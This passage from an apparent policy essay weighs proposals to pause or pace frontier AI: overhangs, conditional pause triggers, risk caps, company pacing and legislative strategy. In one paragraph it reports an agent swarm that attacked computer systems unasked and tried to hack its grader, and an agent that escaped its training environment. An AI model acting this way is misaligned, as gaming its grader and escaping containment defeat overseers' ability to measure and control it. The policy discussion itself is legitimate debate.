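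Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. A cap on research compute leaves chips that a company can switch back to research, and a waiting period leaves a finished model that nobody is using. Methods that a lab has discovered but is not allowed to use can also leak or be stolen and speed up someone else's work. For this reason, annawang's version of the wait lets training continue and restricts only the use of the result.

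They reply that an overhang does net harm only if the harm from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the time gained first. That time is valuable if people use it to secure the models, improve ways of controlling them or negotiate a treaty. A government could also lift the limit gradually. If the limit rose tenfold every six months, a thousandfold increase would take a year and a half instead of happening in a single training run.

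Lifting the limit gradually requires it to hold while every developer has the means to break it, which would be difficult under a treaty between rivals. The AI Futures Project's plan for an international deal includes "mutually assured compute destruction" because idle chips could produce a very fast takeoff if the deal collapsed. A national pause of a few months would build up much less idle compute, so this overhang is a better argument against a long, poorly enforced pause than against a short one.

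### Pausing now, or when a danger appears

An unconditional pause starts on a set date or at a set model size, whatever the models can do. A conditional pause starts when a test or an event reveals a specified danger, and it ends when developers show they can deal with the danger. For example, a law might halt the training of stronger models once any model had completed 80% of the steps needed to copy itself to new computers and keep running there.

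The condition makes the rule easier to accept. Companies don't have to give up anything they are doing now, and people who think the danger is remote can agree to a rule they expect never to apply. The pause would also come when it was most useful. Amodei argues that the 2023 call for a pause "made little sense" because the models of the time could not act as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way. Amodei compares studying alignment in those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, and writes that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

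A conditional pause has a serious defect, though. The test comes after training, so by the time the pause begins, a dangerous model already exists and someone can steal it. A lower trigger would allow a margin, but it would also make the pause more like an unconditional limit and somewhat less appealing.

People may also refuse to admit that the condition has been met. The AI Futures Project would pace AI aggressively from roughly the point when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. It warns that waiting for this point may fail, because the government could change its mind, or models could pass worse milestones before everyone agreed that this one had been reached.

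The events of 2026 support that warning. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded them. In 2023 many people would have accepted this as a reason to stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was being trained. But that was the company's own decision, and other companies were free to continue. A conditional pause needs a law that specifies in advance what triggers it, who does the testing and what happens once it is triggered.

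A trigger could also be an estimate of risk. The AI Futures Project, for example, describes limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month, averaged over the estimates of several independent assessors. With three companies at that limit, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for n months is 0.99^(3n), which falls to 60% after about 17 months. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group chose its figure by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk while staying ahead of China, and it acknowledges how bad the result is.

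In August the group called a well-run version of this rule ideal. It also warned that companies would press the assessors for low risk estimates and that a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. By December Lifland preferred a cap on research compute to rules that depend on judging each model's safety. This preference seems right while assessors have so little to base their estimates on. An auditor can find that a company used 20% of its chips for research when the law allowed 15%, but can hardly prove that its monthly risk was 2% rather than 1%.

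### Halting, slowing and setting one's own pace

MIRI and PauseAI want a halt because they think no one knows how to make superintelligence safe. If they are right, a delay of a few months only postpones the catastrophe. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) applies this argument to the 14-day wait. If six more generations of Claude lead to a system that nobody can stop, six waits add at most 84 days, and only if all progress halts during each one. Like MIRI, Häggström uses the image of a driver in fog near a cliff, with Anthropic slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Häggström thinks companies should stop whatever their competitors do.

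Lifland also wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, but as a first step in negotiations. The United States would stop first to gain time and to show China that it was serious, then try hard to reach an international agreement. If China refused and kept racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. This plan answers part of the objection about China, although it relies on the United States noticing in time that its lead is disappearing.

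Amodei rejects a pause because, he argues, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. The first argument is strong against an American pause but much weaker against the verified global halt that MIRI and PauseAI propose, which would bind those states too. Whether such a halt is feasible depends on politics, over which Amodei has some influence as the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Scientific American reported earlier in 2026 that Anthropic had floated a global mechanism to slow or pause development.

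Amodei instead wants slower progress, and wrote in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment. The 60-day waiting period would provide less than that, about four months by Gould and Bostock's estimate.

Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls this delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the postponement delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Both can be right, because six weeks may set the company back in the race and still make little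 difference to when dangerous models arrive.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present human control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggest perplexity as a measure, which has the problems described earlier.

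Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The plan therefore cannot be placed in the table above, since it would be a halt if the first limit were just below today's models but would change nothing for years if the limit were far above them. The plan does publicly commit OpenAI to the principle that some systems should not be built until people can control them, and a legislature could hold the company to that principle when setting the limit.

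Other critics object to companies having this role at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise its promises when they become inconvenient. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines, and that evaluators without that backing would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Karpf adds that the evaluators would earn far less than the engineers working beside them, and that many would end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate.

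Karpf's objection is convincing against voluntary pacing but weaker against Amodei's November proposals, which would require the evaluators by law and leave companies liable for harm even if they had complied. However, a company that helps to write the law may write in only what it already does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the position on liability but considers even Anthropic's safety practices "woefully inadequate", which would mean that a law bringing every company up to Anthropic's standard would still fall short.

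### Asking for more than a legislature will give

Some campaigners hope that demanding a halt will make a modest law look reasonable. Others fear that it will make the whole subject look absurd and sink the modest law too. PauseAI and MIRI want the halt itself, so for them the demand is not mainly a tactic. The tactical question matters more to people who would be content with audits and waiting periods and wonder whether to ask for more.

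The state laws fit the hopeful view fairly well. In both California and New York, a milder law followed a stricter bill.

The same history also fits the opposite view, since California might have had a transparency law a year earlier if the legislature had started with one. Neither original bill would have imposed a pause, so they show at most that a moderately strict bill can lead to a mild law. A demand to end all frontier training may work differently.

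The federal record is no clearer. In September 2026 Senator Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Amodei published the first call to slow down. Parekh writes that several leading technology executives endorsed Amodei's plan within hours and that Washington then called it a hoax, so even a mild request can evidently draw ridicule. Later that month the White House signed an accord with AI companies which, according to Amodei, advocated steps similar to Anthropic's evaluators. Sanders's proposal may have made those steps look moderate, but the accord could equally have been a response to the summer's incidents.

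The content of the attacks is more informative than their timing. Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered basic functions, and Sacks warned about Silicon Valley. Both objections concerned how many people or products a rule would reach. This suggests that advocates are less likely to discredit themselves by demanding strict treatment of five companies than by demanding that students apply for permission. PauseAI could drop its example of one billion parameters and lose very little protection, since the training runs no longer covered would include those by students.

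Vague demands have a similar weakness. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers a pause a blunder because progress would later resume from a worse position. Leicht is more hopeful about pacing, but warns that until someone defines it, opponents will accuse its supporters of wanting things they don't want. A published bill that contains numbers can be criticized for them, but it makes the accusation easier to refute.

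Asking for too little is also risky, because legislators who have passed a weak law may feel that they have dealt with the problem. California's experience is mildly reassuring, since Becker introduced SB 27, with its cap and waiting period, little more than a year after SB 53 became law. The AI Futures Project likewise expects early, moderate rules to set a precedent and give officials practice. Drafters can make stricter rules more likely to follow by writing them into the first law, for example with a waiting period that rises from 10 days to 90 unless the legislature intervenes.

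A weak law does the most damage if it prevents stronger ones. A US federal law could do this through a preemption clause, which stops states from making their own rules on the same subject. Amodei wants any federal AI law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz would allow only the narrowest preemption. Supporters of a halt could reasonably vote for a 60-day wait on those terms, but they would have good reason to oppose the bill if it barred California from adopting a nine-month wait.
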